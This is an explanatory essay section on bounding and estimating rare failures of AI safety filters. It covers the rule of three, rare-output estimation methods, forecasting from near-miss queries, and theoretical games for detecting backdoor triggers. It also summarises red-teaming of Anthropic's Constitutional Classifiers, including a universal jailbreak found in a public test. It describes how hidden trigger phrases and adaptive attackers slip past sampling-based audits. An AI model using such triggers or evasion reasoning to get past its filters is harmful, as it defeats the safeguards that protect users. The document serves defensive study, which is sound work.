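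## What can be said about the conjunctions nobody has found?

An auditor without a complete list of conjunctions or a proven bound can still use test results. Tests that find no failures can put an upper limit on how often a filter fails on a given kind of traffic, although they don't show which conjunctions remain. Other methods are meant to estimate how often failures too rare to sample occur, or to recognise a hidden rule when it fires.

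### The rule of three

Suppose a filter fails on an unknown share p of messages, and an auditor tests N messages drawn independently from the same source. The chance that every test is clean is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that would still give N clean results 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/N, the auditor would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

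If an auditor runs N tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. A million clean tests therefore limit the rate to about three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures if people use the filter a billion times. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests. For 99.9% confidence, the limit after N clean tests is about 6.9/N. If the auditor sees one failure in N tests, the 95% limit is about 4.7/N.

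The rule assumes nothing about how the filter works, so it covers conjunctions of any length, but it doesn't rule any of them out. Random tests do rule out short conjunctions if they cover every k-way pattern. An AND of 20 evenly balanced features is active in about one random message in a million, so a million random tests would miss it 39% of the time.

The tests also have to be independent, and whoever grades them has to recognise failures. A million messages generated from 1,000 templates may give the auditor little more information than 1,000 messages would. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/N.

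### Why the limit doesn't cover an attacker

The limit applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled. Suppose a filter passes any harmful message that contains a certain odd phrase, and such messages make up one in ten billion of ordinary traffic. A million random tests on that traffic would almost certainly reveal no failures, and the limit of three in a million would be correct. But someone who discovers the phrase can add it to every harmful message, and the filter will pass them all.

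A weaker limit applies to traffic that differs moderately from the test traffic. If no message is more than c times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate is at most c times as high, so the limit becomes 3c/N. With c = 10 and a million tests without a failure, the limit is 30 failures per million messages. In the example of the odd phrase, the attacker makes the triggering messages ten billion times as common, so c is at least ten billion and the limit is useless.

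### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A model's scores can show that it is close to failing even when no test has made it fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether this helps to estimate very small probabilities. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, a one-word output like Llama Guard's decision.

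For each of eight input distributions, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probability of each output token. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,500 model calls. If a token never appeared in that many random tests, the rule of three would only show that its probability is probably below one in 22,000, which is higher than the probability of any token they chose.

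One approach is importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common in the tests and then corrects the estimate for that change. If the auditor makes each feature in the same AND of 20 features present 90% of the time instead of 50%, about 12% of tests trigger the rule. Each hit is then weighted by (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 0.0000078, because such messages are that much rarer in the original distribution. Multiplying the hit rate by this weight gives the correct probability, about one in a million, and 1,000 tests are enough to estimate it to within about 10%. But the auditor has to know which features to make more common, and nobody knows that for an undiscovered conjunction.

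Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to choose inputs. One version measures how much each token raises the target's score, then makes the helpful tokens more common at each position separately. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with high scores, so it can find combinations of tokens.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how often a model produces a target token without needing to find an input that triggers it. It records the model's final activations on n random inputs and splits each into two parts, the part along an important direction and the rest. Pairing every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 real ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token, and it is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

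The table converts their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale into typical error factors. A factor of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

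The version that treats positions separately gets worse as the models get deeper, while the random walk does not. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. But even the random walk needs scores that rise as it approaches a trigger, and it has no such guidance if a classifier's score changes only when all the words of a 20-word conjunction are present.

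They give an extreme example in which searching fails but estimation is easy. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function's output as random gives a good estimate of the chosen output's probability. This reasoning could help with triggers that no search can find, although activation extrapolation did worse than importance sampling in these experiments.

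All the inputs consisted of tokens drawn independently of one another, unlike the tokens in real messages. The error factors also understate the error an auditor should expect, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

### Newer estimators

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the unadjusted estimates on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and so returned zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

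Their own method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in 100 million is the product of eight probabilities of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the level already reached. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each step.

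These estimates were centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token. The best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, the new method did better than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. An auditor of a safety filter would probably also prefer overestimates to underestimates.

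The new method explores a fitted distribution of activations rather than real messages, so it shares a weakness with the Gaussian-mixture certificates for toxicity classifiers, which is that its results depend on how well the distribution fits. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. A hidden trigger might produce activations unlike any in the sample, and the fitted distribution could assign them almost no probability.

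Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (2026) tried to do without samples in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how the activations vary together, and corrections for departures from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. However, the networks had random weights and the inputs followed a bell curve. Training can give a network structure that random weights lack, such as a planted trigger.

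Methods that work on whole texts take a lot of compute. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* compares its method with an earlier one that repeatedly regenerates the ends of texts.

 128,000 generated texts went into a single estimate by the earlier method, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

### Forecasting from the worst queries so far

Developers can also look for a trend in near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies language models whose answers vary between attempts. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds with a specified bad behaviour. A query that has never produced a bad answer may still have a small elicitation probability, which developers can often calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

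The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. It assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor, a pattern that extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts under fairly general conditions. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

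Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries were too low 72% of the time.

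This is useful for extending a test by two or three orders of magnitude, but it assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. The forecast also depends on near misses. If a conjunction has no effect until its last word is present, the other queries contain no evidence of it, and the trend can't predict it.

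Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to reduce it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this by sampling answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and reweighting them to match the original. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs white-box access and a judge that reliably recognises harmful answers.

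Angell and colleagues' results show that one harmless answer to a request proves little about whether a model will ever answer it harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewording had an even larger effect. For one request to the language model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand across 25 rewordings.

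Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, with good results. But all the rewordings came from the same 309 requests, and a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. That is a much easier test than predicting how a model will respond to a new kind of request.

### Recognising a trigger when it fires

An auditor may not need to find a hidden rule in advance if a monitor can recognise it in use. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient audit will detect, but their auditor never sees the message that triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender that message and ask whether the defender can tell that something is wrong. They set this up as a game:

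1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier from a known class, such as all linear rules.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original classifier with a random input, or the altered classifier with the trigger, and has to say which.

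The defender can read the classifier and run it on further random inputs. The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker.

Without limits on computing time, the answer depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With two yes/no features, linear rules can label some sets of three inputs in all eight ways, but no linear rule can label all four possible inputs according to XOR. Their VC dimension is therefore 3, and with n features it is n + 1.

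Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest probability of losing a defender can achieve is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, capped at the 50% that comes from guessing. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to recognise, although it is harder to find by sampling. The defender uses the suspect classifier to label some random inputs, learns a new rule from those labels, and compares the new rule's prediction for the input in question with the suspect classifier's answer. If the trigger is rare, it probably affects none of the labels, so the new rule predicts the original classifier's answer. Repeating this with fresh random inputs and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

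For linear rules on 1,000 features, the VC dimension is 1,001. With 100,000 labelled inputs, the new rule's prediction is wrong at most about 1% of the time. If ε is one in a million, the chance that those inputs include one the attacker changed is at most 10%, and voting reduces the effect of such cases. The figures are much less favourable for large neural networks. If a filter with 12 billion parameters had a VC dimension of about 12 billion, the defender would need far more than 12 billion labelled messages, and the method would work only for triggers much rarer than one in 12 billion.

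Computing time is another obstacle. Christiano and colleagues show that any class a computer can learn efficiently is also efficiently defendable. But under cryptographic assumptions, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, because an attacker can scramble the altered circuit so thoroughly that reading it doesn't help. A defence that works for every neural network is therefore unlikely, although networks from ordinary training may be easier to defend.

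Decision trees are a more encouraging case. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input by running the tree on it once, because each path through a tree is a conjunction and a rare conjunction has to be long. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after j questions in the original tree and k questions in the altered one. The two trees give different answers on every input that matches both paths, and such inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of the total. If the trees disagree on at most ε = 2^−60 of inputs and j is at most 20, k must be at least 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input takes more than 20 questions less than 0.1% of the time and takes 40 or more at most about once in a billion times. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 40 questions or more, without listing any paths beforehand.

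The game's main assumption is that the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could make the two cases impossible to tell apart. People who attack a real filter do choose their own messages. The flaw they exploit may also have arisen by accident in training, and then there is no clean original for comparison. The theory is a good reason to monitor how a filter reaches its decisions while it is in use, but it doesn't yet provide a monitor for transformers.

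### What thousands of hours of attacks showed

The best public evidence about a full-sized filter comes from attempts to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic fine-tuned from its language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard that same model. Through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. The set had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a later system on eight questions. An answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

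| | *Constitutional Classifiers* | *Constitutional Classifiers++* |
|---|---|---|
| Attack time | about 4,720 hours | over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | none | none |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | up 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more than with no filter | 40 times less than Anthropic's baseline filter |

The 2025 column combines figures from two versions. The attackers' hours are from an early version that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, while the refusal and cost figures are from an improved one. In an automated test of the improved version, 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without the filter. Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, and one participant found a universal jailbreak.

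The 2026 system uses less compute because a light classifier screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. A refusal rate of 0.05% is still 500 refusals per million requests, and most of those are probably mistakes, since few people ask about such weapons.

The rule of three assumes independent tests, and hours of attack aren't independent. Attackers learn from each attempt, one of them may be far more skilled than the rest, and an idea that works once will keep working for everyone who hears of it. If the hours were independent, no success in 4,720 hours would give an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. The 4,720 is an estimate with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and at the lower end the limit would be about one per 1,100 hours. The limit is also of little use for judging automated searches, which can try far more messages in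 an hour than a person can.

These tests address the main weakness of random sampling, because the people choosing the messages wanted the filter to fail. They are good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find for people with those skills, incentives and time. They don't measure how many weaknesses remain, because a filter with one undiscovered trigger could have produced the same clean record as a filter with a thousand. An attacker who needs the answer to only one question also doesn't need a universal jailbreak.
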